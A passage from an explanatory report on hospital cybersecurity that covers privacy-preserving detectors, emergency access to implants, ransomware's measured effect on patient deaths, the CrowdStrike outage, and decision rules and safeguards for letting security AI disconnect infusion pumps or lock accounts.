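The usual way to train a machine-learning model with differential privacy is to limit how much each record can change the model in a training step, then add noise to the sum of those changes. In *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, Abadi, Chu and colleagues (2016) measured how much accuracy this loses. Their model for recognising handwritten digits was 98.3% accurate without privacy, 95% at ε = 2 and 90% at ε = 0.5. The two results with privacy used a slightly weaker form of the guarantee, which can fail with a very small probability.

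Digits are an easy case because all ten are about equally common, whereas attacks are rare. *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov, 2019) found that private training reduces accuracy most for groups with few examples in the data, and a new attack has few or none.

Strong differential privacy limits how much a detector can learn from the first few victims of a new attack, and better engineering can't fully solve this because the limit follows from the definition. Suppose an attack has reached one patient's pump, and a detector trained without that patient's data would have a 10% chance of learning to recognise it. Adding the data at ε = 0.5 can raise that chance to at most 16.5%. For k patients the limit is e^(kε) times the original chance, which is about 45% for three patients. For five patients it exceeds 100% and so no longer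 restricts anything.

This problem can be hard to see in an overall accuracy figure. If one connection in 10,000 is an attack, a detector that stops catching any attacks loses only 0.01 percentage points of accuracy. A supplier who reports a small loss of accuracy from private training should also report the share of each type of attack that the detector catches, starting with the rarest.

Hospitals can often share what they know about an attack without revealing anything about a patient. The unknown address identifies the attacker, so a hospital can share it immediately without adding noise. Engineers can also replay the attack on a spare pump and train the detector on the resulting traffic. Differential privacy would then apply only to records of normal traffic, which are plentiful and describe real patients. This seems much better than adding noise to everything. It also needn't affect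 the hospital's own alarms, since the staff treating the patient are supposed to know which pump is affected.

### Explanations can expose training data

An explanation reveals extra information about the model, which may include details about the people whose data trained it. This is clearest when the explanation cites a similar past case. If a nurse reads in an alert that tonight's traffic resembles an incident on another ward in March, the nurse may work out which patient was involved.

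Feature scores can leak information less directly. In *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2021) studied explanations that measure how much small changes in each input affect the output. Models' predictions tend to be more confident for records in the training data, so small changes to those records often affect the output less. An attacker can use this difference to guess whose records were in the training data. They also found that explanations based on training examples can reveal much of a dataset, and that people from minorities and others with unusual records are more exposed.

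The risk is greatest if outsiders can request unlimited explanations, and small when a night nurse reads one alert. The hospital could use examples from invented or replayed incidents, limit how many explanations each account can request, and show detailed scores only to the analyst. Training the model with differential privacy would also limit what any explanation can reveal about one patient, but it would still make the model worse at detecting rare attacks.

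### The implant and the doctor without a password

Privacy protections that keep strangers out can also block a doctor in an emergency. Suppose a woman with an implanted defibrillator, which corrects dangerous heart rhythms with an electric shock, collapses while travelling abroad. The emergency doctor has never met her and has no password for the implant, but needs to read its settings and may need to change them.

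Weak security would also be dangerous. In *Pacemakers and Implantable Cardiac Defibrillators* (2008), Halperin, Heydt-Benjamin and colleagues used radio equipment in a laboratory to read a patient's details from a commercial defibrillator and change its treatment settings. Loi and colleagues list similar attacks on other implants, such as making a drug pump deliver the wrong dose. They also list emergency access among the things that can be lost when security is strengthened. There are three main ways to preserve emergency access.

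Emergency override, often called "break the glass", lets staff open a record they wouldn't normally see if they give a reason, and someone reviews the access later. This suits hospital records because the users can be identified and could lose their jobs for misusing it. But staff can come to use it routinely. Røstad and Edsberg (2006) examined a month of access logs from a Norwegian health region and found that about 43% of users had used the override and had opened about 54% of patients' records that way. That is too many to review carefully. AI could pick out unusual cases, such as a nurse opening the record of a neighbour who isn't on the ward. Later review is much less useful for an implant, because an attacker may be anonymous and the review can't undo a shock the device has already delivered.

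With proximity-based access, the implant grants access to any device that is close enough. *Proximity-Based Access Control for Implantable Medical Devices* (Rasmussen, Castelluccia and colleagues, 2009) proposed measuring the distance with ultrasound. The implant sends a radio message, the doctor's device answers with sound, and the implant times the reply. In air, sound takes about 0.3 milliseconds to travel 10 centimetres and 29 milliseconds to travel 10 metres, and a distant attacker can't make it go faster. However, the researchers found that a strong radio signal could make an unshielded sound receiver register a reply that nobody had sent. Someone pressed against the patient on a crowded train could also get close enough to gain access.

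An outside guard is a device, separate from the implant, that the patient wears. Gollakota, Hassanieh and colleagues built one for *They Can Hear Your Heartbeats* (2011). It jams unauthorised radio commands to the implant and scrambles what eavesdroppers receive, while still passing messages to and from approved equipment. In an emergency the doctor takes it off. It has its own battery, so it doesn't drain the implant's, and it works with implants that patients already have. But it doesn't protect a patient who forgets to wear it, and a thief can remove it as easily as a doctor can.

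| Method | Can an unknown doctor get in? | Main weakness | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override with later audit | Yes, with a staff account | Review comes after any harm | Hospital records |
| Proximity | Yes, at the bedside with the right equipment | An attacker can also get close | New implants |
| Outside guard | Yes, by removing it | The patient must wear and charge it | Existing implants and patients at special risk |

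Requiring proximity for access seems the best default for a new implant, because most people who touch an unconscious patient's chest are trying to help, and a remote attacker could otherwise threaten many patients at once. The implant could also let a nearby stranger read its settings and deliver a few emergency treatments, but require a password for lasting changes. It should record every access so that the patient's own doctor can find out what happened.

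Patients should have a say as well. Loi and colleagues suggest that the priority medical ethics often gives to autonomy could extend to conflicts over security. A woman hiding from a violent ex-partner may prefer the guard, while someone with frequent heart problems may want the implant to be easy to access. A patient can't make that choice while unconscious, so her doctor needs to ask her when she receives the implant.

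### When patients send their data to an app

A patient can also deliberately take health data out of the hospital's protection. In the United States, the Privacy Rule under HIPAA, the main federal health privacy law, binds hospitals, insurers and the companies that handle data for them. According to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, the health department published changes to the rule on 19 November 2026, and they take effect on 19 January 2027. Organisations then have 180 days to comply, until about mid-July 2027.

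The changes make it easier to send records to a "personal health application". *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule* (Pennic, 2026) describes this as an app that serves the consumer and is not managed by a HIPAA-covered organisation or contractor. Transfers to such apps will be free. Hospitals will have 15 days to answer a request for records, half the previous limit, with one possible 30-day extension. According to *New HIPAA rule strengthens patients’ access through personal health apps* (Health Data Management, 2026), patients have a right to receive their data through an app if the hospital can produce it in the form the app needs.

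For some patients, an app that gathers all their health records in one place, perhaps with an AI assistant to search them, will be a great relief. Kristen Valdes, who runs a company that connects health records, described using more than 40 patient portals for a daughter with a rare disease. In a case like that, the app could reveal a dangerous gap between two specialists' records.

However, HIPAA doesn't keep protecting data once a patient moves it to a personal health app. *HHS Proposes Significant Changes to the HIPAA Privacy Rule*, a commentary by the law firm Katten on the original 2021 proposal, explains that HIPAA's privacy and security duties don't apply to such an app because it doesn't act for a hospital or insurer. Pennic reports that the final definition keeps this separation. The same technology company may offer one AI assistant to hospitals and another to patients, and only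 the first will come under HIPAA. If a patient sends six months of home-monitor readings to the second, the hospital can no longer enforce its limits on retention or training.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) also enforces a rule that requires many health apps to notify users of a breach. The FTC's *On Breaches by Health Apps and Other Connected Devices* (2021) explained that a breach includes an app sharing sensitive health information without the user's permission, as well as theft by an outsider. The agency has since withdrawn that statement. Its *Rescission of Policy Statement* gives as one reason that a 2024 update of the rule had superseded the statement, so the duty to notify remains. But that duty mostly helps after the information has got out, and an app may get permission through terms that few people read.

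Congress may close part of the gap. Johnson (2026), in *Bill Seeking HIPAA-like Protections for Consumer Health Data Advanced by Senate Committee*, reports that a bill covering data from health apps and wearable devices has gone to the full Senate. *The Senate Rewrote HIPRA*, a commentary by the health-data company Sahha, adds that the bill would have the health department decide how a "minimum necessary" standard applies to data used to train and run AI. This standard would be close to the training requirement for the hospital's own log. The committee also removed a provision that would have required apps to tell users that HIPAA doesn't protect their data. Until a law requires that warning, a hospital can give it on the screen where the patient approves the transfer.

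## How do cyberattacks and security measures harm patients?

Ransomware can expose a patient's private records, as a leaky app can, but it can also lock them. The patient may then be physically harmed because the people treating them can't read the records. Security measures can have a similar effect if they slow staff down or crash the computers they are supposed to protect.

### From a locked network to a harmed patient

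If ransomware spreads through the hospital that owns the infusion pump, the pump may keep running, but nobody can open the patient record or reach the pump's server. The table shows how such failures can harm patients.

| What fails | What staff do instead | How a patient may come to harm |
|---|---|---|
| Patient records | Write on paper and rely on what patients remember | A nurse gives a drug without knowing about an allergy |
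| Laboratory links | Carry or phone through results | A doctor learns of a heart attack hours late |
| Scanners and emergency department systems | Ask ambulances to go elsewhere | A stroke patient travels further and joins a longer queue |
| Monitors and pagers | Check patients in person and look for doctors on foot | Nobody notices that a patient is getting worse, or help comes too late |

Straw, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*, found examples of all of these. They reviewed 59 case studies from 13 countries, searched health forums on Reddit, and identified 316 harms or serious risks to patients. In one study, the share of hip-fracture patients who developed pressure ulcers in hospital rose from 2.1% before an attack to 3.1% afterwards. In another, visits to a cancer infusion centre initially fell by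 63%.

Two groups of patients seem especially vulnerable when digital systems fail. The first is people with a stroke, cardiac arrest or major injury, who can't wait for treatment. The second is people who depend on these systems to stay well and can deteriorate quickly without them. For example, someone with diabetes may lose access to a glucose sensor at home, become dangerously ill and then arrive at a hospital that can't process blood tests.

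Most of this evidence consists of case reports and staff accounts, which show what can go wrong but not how often. *Characteristics of short-term acute care hospitals that experienced a ransomware attack* reports that nearly 75% of ransomware attacks on US hospitals disrupted care, but a disruption doesn't always injure anyone. Researchers need to compare attacked hospitals with hospitals that were not under attack to find out whether more patients die.

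### Deaths among patients already in hospital

In *Hacked to Pieces?*, Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026) make the best comparison so far. They combined a security company's data, breach reports to the US health department and news coverage into a database of 374 ransomware attacks on health-care providers from 2016 to 2021. Of these, 74 affected 163 hospitals. They linked the hospitals to claims from Medicare, the US federal insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over.

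In the first week of a ransomware attack, the number of patients a hospital treated fell by 17–24%, then recovered within three weeks, according to the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients*. This drop makes the effect on deaths hard to study, because a hospital that sends ambulances away also changes which patients it treats. Neprash and colleagues therefore focused on patients already in hospital when the attack began, since the attack could not have affected who was admitted.

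These patients differ from the average patient in another way. Anyone still in hospital on a particular date is more likely to be having a long stay, and so to be seriously ill. The researchers dealt with this through a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = (death rate of patients present at the start − death rate of patients who had already left, at attacked hospitals) − (the same difference at comparison hospitals)

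The patients who had already left came from the five weeks before the attack. The simplest version of the calculation, in the appendix by Neprash and colleagues, gives a difference of 3.95 percentage points at attacked hospitals and 2.77 points at comparison hospitals, which were not attacked. The estimated effect of the attack is the gap between these figures, 1.18 points. The main version also adjusts for age, chronic illnesses, intensive care and other features of each stay.

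The researchers used two comparison groups. The first was similar hospitals in the same state but in a different region for specialist care, so that patients diverted from the attacked hospital wouldn't distort the result. The second was hospitals that suffered an attack at least five weeks later.

| Comparison group | Average death rate | Estimated increase | Relative increase | Approximate 95% confidence interval |
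|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar hospitals in the same state | 3.74% | 1.27 points | 34% | 0.4 to 2.1 points |
| Hospitals attacked later | 3.64% | 1.40 points | 38% | 0.5 to 2.3 points |

Among Medicare patients who were already in hospital when a cyberattack began, deaths rose from just under 4 in 100 to about 5 in 100, or one extra death for every 70 to 80 patients. Straw and colleagues report a total of 69 to 76 extra deaths over six years, which implies that about 5,400 Medicare patients were in hospital when the attacks began.

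This fairly strong causal claim assumes that death rates at the two sets of hospitals would have moved in parallel without the attacks. Attacked hospitals were larger and had a higher death rate in 2019, 3.1% against 2.7%, but a constant gap doesn't matter because the method compares changes within each hospital over time. Nothing the researchers measured in the previous week, including deaths, predicted when an attack would come. Without the two largest attacks, the estimates were slightly lower, at 1.15 and 1.26 points, and the 1.15-point estimate was only marginally significant.

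The sample limits how well the result applies to hospitals today. It covers only patients in traditional Medicare, in which the government pays hospitals directly, so it omits most younger people and everyone in a private Medicare plan. Many of the attacks happened in 2020 and 2021, when the pandemic had already strained hospitals. The researchers also couldn't separate the harm caused by the attackers from the effects of the hospital's own response. Hospitals often disconnect working systems to stop ransomware from spreading, as Ireland's health service did nationwide in 2021. Some of the extra deaths may have resulted from such shutdowns, although leaving the network running might have been worse.

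### What changed before publication

An earlier working paper with the same title, by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, gave lower estimates that are still in circulation. SecureWorld (2024) reported a death toll that matches them.

| | Earlier version | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in volume in the first week | 17–25% | 17–24% |
| Rise in deaths, compared with hospitals in the same state | 0.77 points (21%) | 1.27 points (34%) |
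| Rise in deaths, compared with hospitals attacked later | 1.2 points (36%) | 1.40 points (38%) |
| Estimated deaths among Medicare patients | 42–67 | 69–76 |

The 0.77-point estimate was marginally significant (P = 0.07). It came from a comparison with general hospitals across the state, whereas the published version uses a smaller group chosen to resemble the attacked hospitals. Matching is a sensible improvement, but the result moved from 21% to 34%, so it depends quite heavily on the choice of comparison group. The two published estimates are closer to each other than the earlier ones were, which is reassuring.

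In the working paper, deaths in hospital rose, but deaths within 30 days showed no similar increase. The estimated change in 30-day deaths was 0.17 points, with a margin of error of about one point either way, so a substantial rise may have gone undetected. The attack may also have delayed the discharge of some patients, who then died in hospital instead of soon after leaving. In that case, fewer lives would have been lost than the in-hospital figures suggest.

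McGlave and colleagues also found that deaths rose more during the 31 most disruptive attacks (36–55%) and among Black patients (62–73%). Other research also shows that Black patients fare worse when hospitals are under strain. Both estimates come from smaller groups and from the earlier calculations, so the direction of the effects is more reliable than their exact size.

Other attacks have had little detectable effect on death rates. WannaCry, ransomware that spread worldwide in May 2017, hit many hospitals in the UK's National Health Service (NHS). *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) found about 6% fewer admissions a day at infected hospitals but no significant difference in deaths. However, it counted only deaths in emergency departments, and the attack ended within a day. *Impact of primary to secondary care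 data sharing on care quality* reports that hospitals affected by WannaCry had a higher mortality index for 2017 as a whole. This is only an association. Such a short attack is unlikely to have raised a whole year's deaths, and hospitals with outdated computers may have had other problems too.

### What happens at the hospital next door

When one hospital turns ambulances away, another has to take them. On 1 May 2021 ransomware hit Scripps Health, which runs four hospitals in San Diego County, and disrupted it for four weeks. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* (Dameff, Tully and colleagues, 2023) examines two nearby emergency departments that belonged to a different organisation and had working computers.

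| Measure at the two departments | Four weeks before | Four weeks of the attack | Four weeks after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits per day | 218 | 251 | 239 |
| Ambulance arrivals | 1,741 | 2,354 | 1,920 |
| Patients who left without seeing a clinician | 158 | 360 | 260 |
| Median wait for a treatment space | 21 minutes | 31 minutes | 23 minutes |
| Confirmed strokes | 22 | 47 | 28 |

Across the county, the combined time hospitals spent turning ambulances away rose from a median of 27 hours a day to 47. The departments handled twice as many strokes, yet the median time from arrival to a brain scan was 18 minutes, compared with 19 before the attack. Staff may have prioritized the most urgent patients while others waited or gave up.

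These findings are associations, and the study had no comparison group. In the month after Scripps recovered, daily visits were still almost 10% above their pre-attack level, which could be a lingering effect of the attack or part of a general rise in visits that spring. Dameff and colleagues mention seasonal changes and infectious disease as possible explanations, but the sudden jump in ambulance arrivals is hard to attribute to either.

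Straw and colleagues describe a later study of cardiac arrests near a hospital hit by a cyberattack. Among people whose hearts stopped outside hospital, survival with good brain function fell from 40% to 4.5% during the attack. Few people have a cardiac arrest near any one hospital in a month, so a handful of patients could account for much of the drop. A larger study is needed before anyone treats the result as typical.

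Wider evidence confirms that ransomware attacks crowd nearby hospitals, but not that they cause deaths. Abouk and Powell (2024), in *Ransomware Attacks, ED Visits and Inpatient Admissions in Targeted and Nearby Hospitals*, examined eight attacks that disrupted 15 Californian hospitals between 2014 and 2020. The largest rise in emergency visits at nearby hospitals was 7.1%, in the third week, according to *Drop in ED Visits, Admissions Seen in Hospitals Targeted by Ransomware*. McGlave and colleagues found that nearby hospitals took in nearly all the emergency patients that attacked hospitals lost. Attacks hit only about 4% of US hospitals during their study period but affected around a quarter of hospital markets.

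Neprash and colleagues estimated that the death rate among patients already in neighbouring hospitals rose by 0.13 percentage points, against an average of 4.0%, a difference that chance could easily explain. The confidence interval extends to about 0.4 points, which allows for a modest increase but not one as large as at the attacked hospitals. The estimate for the single nearest hospital is too imprecise to exclude even a rise of 0.9 points. Records of inpatient deaths also omit people who give up on a crowded waiting room and die at home.

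Distance between hospitals probably makes the harm to patients worse. According to *What happens to rural hospitals during a ransomware attack?* (2024), attacks cut admissions by similar amounts in rural and urban hospitals, but the nearest unaffected hospital was four to seven times further away for the rural ones. The study did not measure deaths. *New study to examine the effects of ransomware attacks* (McDill, 2026) announces a project led by Neprash that will look more closely at rural hospitals and those serving poorer patients.

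### A blood-testing company in London

A cyberattack can disrupt patient care without reaching a hospital's own computers. On 3 June 2024, ransomware disabled the systems of Synnovis, which processes blood tests for hospitals and family doctors in south-east London. The hospitals could still see patients, but they lost most of their capacity to test blood. The two worst-affected hospital trusts had to postpone 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures, according to NHS England.

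Blood transfusions were particularly difficult. Hospitals could not quickly match patients' blood types, so they relied on type O, which most patients can receive in an emergency. This affected the national blood supply, and the NHS had to appeal to donors for more.

Straw and colleagues cite reports of 170 incidents of patient harm from the attack, but the count alone doesn't show how serious they were. The evidence for the death that King's College Hospital acknowledged in 2025 is an investigation of one patient's care. The investigation supports a causal link between the attack and that death, but not the claim that the patient would certainly have lived without the attack. It also doesn't show how many similar deaths were never investigated.

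Hospitals probably miss some of the harm that cyberattacks do to patients. Straw and colleagues point out that staff usually report safety incidents through the same computers that an attack disables, and that some staff wrote on Reddit that they feared losing their jobs if they spoke up.

### What staff surveys can show

Surveys produce some of the most quoted but weakest figures on this subject. In 2024 the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, surveyed 648 IT and security staff at US health-care organisations for Proofpoint, which sells security software. Among those whose organisations had suffered disruption to care, 28% said death rates had gone up.

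IT staff are well placed to report that a system failed or a clinic closed, but they, like almost everyone else inside a single hospital, are badly placed to detect a rise in deaths. By Neprash and colleagues' estimate, a hospital with 200 Medicare inpatients when an attack begins would have about ten deaths among them instead of the usual seven or eight. Differences of that size often occur by chance. The survey is better read as evidence that many staff believe attacks kill patients, a belief the Medicare research supports with separate evidence.

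### Slower heart tests after a data breach

Security measures can also harm patients by delaying care. A person who arrives at hospital with chest pain needs an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, within minutes. The test starts later if the nurse has to enter a longer password, confirm the login on a phone and log in again because the screen has timed out.

Choi, Johnson and Lehmann (2019) matched the government's list of data breaches to public figures on heart-attack care at 3,025 US hospitals between 2012 and 2016. They compared changes at hospitals that had suffered a breach with changes at hospitals that had not. About one hospital in ten had been breached, according to Krebs on Security (2019). In the three years after a breach, the time from arrival to an ECG rose by as much as 2.7 minutes. The share of heart-attack patients who died within 30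 days rose by as much as 0.36 percentage points, or 36 extra deaths for every 10,000 patients. Choi and colleagues, quoted by HIPAA Journal, compare this increase with a normal year's improvement in survival.

The researchers attribute the change to the security measures that hospitals introduce after a breach. Vanderbilt University's *Data breach fixes could impact patient care* (2019) gives stronger passwords, extra identity checks and faster automatic logouts as likely examples. The study had data on breaches and outcomes but not on which hospitals adopted which measures, so the researchers inferred the measures' role.

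Other explanations fit the same pattern. An earlier version of the research, *Do Hospital Data Breaches Reduce Patient Care Quality?* (Choi and Johnson, 2019), suggested that the breach itself might disrupt care, or that the cost of dealing with it might take money away from patients. The official list also mixes very different events, from stolen laptops to cyberattacks. A hospital that loses a laptop may be badly run in ways that also affect its heart patients, and if its management was getting worse, the comparison would pick up that effect.

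Dameff, Pfeffer and Longhurst (2019), in *Cybersecurity implications for hospital quality*, add that the comparison hospitals very likely tightened their security during the same years. If so, the study compared hospitals that added more security with hospitals that added somewhat less. That might hide part of the harm, or something other than security might explain the difference.

The increase in deaths also seems large for a 2.7-minute ECG delay. *Time Delay to Treatment and Mortality in Primary Angioplasty for Acute Myocardial Infarction* (2004) found that each 30-minute delay in reopening a blocked artery was associated with a 7.5% relative increase in deaths over the following year. At that rate, 2.7 minutes would raise deaths by about 0.7%. If 14 in 100 heart-attack patients normally die within a month, that is an increase of 0.1 percentage points, well short of 0.36. This calculation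 is rough, but it suggests that the ECG delay doesn't explain all the extra deaths. Slow logins could also delay other care, or the deaths could have other causes as well.

Security measures are associated with patient deaths, and they could plausibly contribute to them by slowing staff down. A hospital can easily test whether they slow staff by timing people before and after it changes the login system. It could also let nurses in the emergency department unlock a computer with a badge, which may be faster and safer than a password on a sticky note. Dameff, Pfeffer and Longhurst agree with Choi and colleagues that attacks on essential hospital systems probably threaten patients more than security measures do.

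### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024 an update to CrowdStrike's Falcon, which monitors computers for signs of intrusion, caused a failure on the scale of a major attack. The update contained a programming error, and Windows computers that installed it crashed and could not restart properly. Staff had to go to each machine to repair it.

*Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used an existing system for detecting ransomware attacks on hospitals. Every few hours, the system sent signals to the hospitals' internet addresses and recorded which ones replied. On the day of the outage, 759 of the 2,232 US hospitals with data (34%) showed disruptions.

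The researchers then tried to work out what 1,098 failed services were for. They judged that 239 (22%) were directly involved in patient care, including systems for viewing scans, reading records and monitoring babies before birth. More than half were irrelevant to care or could not be identified. Of the disruptions that the address scans detected, 58% ended within six hours and 8% lasted more than two days.

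The update crashed computers, but it may not have caused every disruption in the study. The researchers didn't confirm that each affected hospital used Falcon, and a Microsoft cloud service had a separate outage at about the same time. Chance is an unlikely explanation, though, because connections to patient records failed 128 times on the day of the update, compared with about six times a day in the preceding two weeks.

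It is unknown whether the outages harmed patients. Tully and colleagues measured services, not patients' health, and a ward may have had a paper backup for a system that appeared to be down from outside. They also studied only organisations that use Epic, a widely used patient-record system. It would be wrong to apply the 34% rise in deaths from ransomware to these hospitals, because most outages lasted hours, not weeks. But a short outage may still be harmful, since the loss of a fetal monitor can matter within minutes.

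CrowdStrike has since promised to release such updates in stages and to give customers more control over when they install them. A hospital with 5,000 computers could install each update on 50 office machines and wait an hour before installing it on the wards. The other 4,950 computers would go without the newest protection for that hour, which is a risk if an attack is already spreading. That risk seems well worth taking on most days, and the hospital could keep a faster process for emergencies. Security AI needs the same precaution when its supplier changes the model, because a bad update could make it classify normal pumps as attackers without crashing anything. The harm would then depend on what the AI has permission to do.

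## When may AI cut off a device or an account?

A hospital that lets security AI disconnect a pump at every alarm should expect most disconnections to be mistakes, even with a very good detector, because attacks are rare compared with normal traffic.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a hospital network has a million events a day, such as connections and logins, and ten are malicious. Its detector catches 99% of malicious events and wrongly flags 0.1% of normal ones.

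| | Events per day | Alarms per day |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 10 | 9.9 |
| Normal | 999,990 | about 1,000 |

About ten alarms are real and 1,000 are false, so only about 1% of alarms indicate an attack. The general formula comes from Bayes' theorem:

P(attack given an alarm) = d × b / [d × b + f × (1 − b)]

Here d is the detection rate, f is the false-alarm rate and b is the base rate, the share of all events that are malicious. People who assume that "99% detection" means 99% of alarms are real ignore b, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

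Catching all ten attacks would hardly change the result. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 100,000. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) gives a similar figure for a small office network with a million log records and two intrusions a day. At that rate, 58% of alarms would be real if the detector caught 70% of the malicious records. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, only 2% would be real even with perfect detection, and Axelsson expected that after so many false alarms nobody would care about the next one. Axelsson acknowledges that the inputs were guesses, but a hospital can replace them with its own counts.

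One remedy is to wait for more evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that acting on every alarm is costly and ignoring them all makes the detector useless, and it proposes rules for how long to wait before responding. If two alarms about the same pump were independent, the second would raise the probability of an attack from 1% to about 91%. But they rarely are. If the manufacturer has moved its update server, for example, the pump will set off the same false alarm every time it looks for an update. Checking the manufacturer's list of addresses would provide better evidence than a second alarm from the same detector.

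### A rule for the pump

Let p be the probability that the alarm is real, H the harm that disconnecting the pump would prevent if it is, and D the harm that disconnection does in any case. Leaving the pump connected has an expected harm of p × H. Disconnecting it has a harm of D. The hospital should therefore disconnect the pump only if:

p × H > D, or p > D / H

Suppose H is 100 and D is 5, on any scale that measures harm to patients. The threshold is 5 / 100, or 5%, so an alarm with a 1% chance of being real doesn't justify disconnection. If D falls to 0.5 because the pump can keep infusing safely offline, the threshold falls to 0.5% and the same alarm justifies disconnection.

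The hospital could also reach the first threshold by improving the detector, but false alarms would have to fall from 1,000 a day to fewer than 190. Making the pump safe offline is probably the better option, because it also protects the patient when the network fails for other reasons.

D is rarely zero, even for a pump that works offline. In 2015 a researcher found that an attacker could take remote control of an older pump, the Symbiq. ICS-CERT's *Hospira Symbiq Infusion System Vulnerability* (2015), an advisory from a US government security team, suggested disconnecting the pump from the network. It also warned that staff would then have to update each pump's drug library by hand, which takes a lot of work and can lead to typing errors. D therefore grows the longer a pump stays disconnected. An hour offline may do no harm, but a month leaves a ward with dose limits that are out of date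 or typed by hand.

D also depends on how staff use the device. The FDA advised that patients who didn't need remote monitoring could keep their Contec monitors, as long as someone unplugged the network cable and switched off any wireless connection.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule covers one pump at a time, but attacks can spread. The FDA warned that an attacker might exploit every vulnerable Contec monitor on a network at once. Suppose an attack on the pump has a 30% chance of reaching 20 others and doing the same harm to each. H rises from 100 to 100 + 0.3 × 20 × 100 = 700. With D at 5, the threshold falls from 5% to about 0.7%.

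One mistake can also affect many devices. A detector that wrongly flags one pump for contacting a new update server will flag every pump of that model, and a ward can cope with one disconnected pump much more easily than with forty. At the 0.5% threshold, the hospital in the example would make about 1,000 wrong disconnections a day if every alarm concerned a pump. The rule allows this because 1,010 disconnections, at a harm of 0.5 each, do a total harm of 505 and prevent a harm of 990. In practice, the nurses would be overwhelmed long before the evening, and D would rise above 0.5.

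All three numbers are also uncertain. If p could be anywhere between 2% and 15%, a threshold of 5% is little help in deciding what to do, and the sensible response is one that staff can easily undo while they find out more. An attacker may exploit the rule by making a pump's traffic look suspicious so that the security AI disconnects it.

The most useful correction is to add more options. In this invented example, blocking the unknown address does little harm but leaves an intruder other routes.

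| Response | Harm of the response | Harm remaining if the attack is real | Expected harm at p = 1% | At p = 10% | At p = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert staff only | 0 | 100 | 1.0 | 10.0 | 50.0 |
| Block the unknown address | 0.2 | 20 | 0.4 | 2.2 | 10.2 |
| Disconnect the pump | 5 | 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Each option's expected harm is the value in the second column plus p times the value in the third. Blocking the address has the least expected harm when p is between 0.25% and 24%, and disconnecting the pump has the least when p is higher. Without the option to block the address, the hospital would have disconnected the pump at a p of 10%, with more than twice the expected harm of blocking.

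### Smaller steps and a way back

Factories and power stations have faced this problem for longer than hospitals. They call computers that control physical equipment "operational technology". The *Healthcare and Public Health Sector Advisory Bulletin* from ASPR, the US health department's emergency-preparedness agency, refers hospitals with connected medical devices to federal guidance on this technology. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology*, published in April 2026 with the FBI and other departments, gives more recent advice. "Zero trust" means designing a network as if an attacker were already inside.

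The first requirement is a graded response. CISA warns that aggressively isolating equipment can cause safety incidents, and suggests that "soft segmentation", a carefully defined dividing line within the network, may be a better first step. For the pump, the AI could block an unknown address without human approval, restrict the pump to its own server if the evidence grows stronger, and disconnect it only under conditions the hospital has written down.

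The hospital also needs a list of devices that the AI may never disconnect, such as ventilators. The list has to depend on the current treatment, not just the device model, because the same pump may deliver saline on Monday and the drug that keeps a patient's blood pressure up on Tuesday. The hospital can update the list from the patient record or have a nurse mark the pump. Attackers may prefer devices that the AI can't cut off, so these devices need stricter firewalls and a spare nearby.

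Safe local operation means that a disconnected pump continues at its set rate, keeps its last drug library and sounds an alarm to show that it is offline. CISA similarly recommends that whole zones of a network be able to keep essential functions running without outside connections.

There should be a time limit for restoring a device or account that AI has cut off. For example, a hospital might require that a nurse can reconnect a pump within two minutes, and test this at night with only the staff on that shift. The test should show whether the nurse can reconnect the pump at the bedside or has to phone someone who has gone home.

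Someone must also have the authority to decide. CISA advises organisations to define in advance when and where to disconnect systems and who may do it. A hospital should have someone with this authority on every shift, and that person needs clinical advice as well as technical knowledge. TechTarget describes a playbook from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, in which the response team notifies clinical leaders and coordinates disconnection with changes to the patient's care.

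Finally, staff have to rehearse the fallback. CISA recommends reviewing response plans every quarter and testing them at least once a year, and ASPR TRACIE's *Healthcare System Cybersecurity Readiness and Response Considerations* (2021) offers hospitals checklists for working without their computers. A rehearsal can show that the paper dosing charts are out of date, or that only one person on the ward knows how to program the pump by hand.

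Some hospitals rehearse a much less selective response. Dark Reading's *Protecting Hospital Networks From 'Code Dark' Scenarios* describes an emergency code at Children's National Hospital in Washington, DC, for staff throughout the building to disconnect devices wherever they can. This may be right when ransomware is spreading between machines. But *Prepare Now for Critical Device Security Incidents* quotes guidance to prioritize keeping clinical systems available over preventing data leaks, so such an order needs exceptions that every nurse knows.

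### Locking an account

The same reasoning applies when security AI suspects that someone has stolen a nurse's password. Suspending the account stops the thief, but it may also stop the nurse from reading an allergy warning or opening the drug cabinet. The AI could first ask for a second proof of identity, or block bulk downloads and changes to device settings while leaving the records of patients on the ward readable. A thief could still read those few records, which is a real but limited loss of privacy.

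CISA calls emergency access "non-negotiable" and suggests "break-glass" accounts that expire quickly and leave a detailed record. Each ward could keep the login details for one in a sealed envelope. The AI should alert someone whenever anyone uses the account, but should not be able to suspend it.

### A hazard analysis, step by step

A hazard analysis is a way to find out how a system could hurt someone before it does. ISO 14971, the main standard for medical devices, defines risk as a combination of how likely harm is and how severe it would be. The example below, with invented figures, shows roughly how the standard's process would apply to a security AI that can disconnect pumps.

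1. **Describe the intended use and foreseeable misuse.** The AI watches pump traffic and may disconnect a pump. Staff may wrongly assume that it also checks whether the infusion is running.
2. **Trace how harm could happen.** The manufacturer moves its update server, the AI treats the new address as an attack and disconnects the pump, a doctor's order for a lower dose never arrives, and the patient continues to receive too much sedative.
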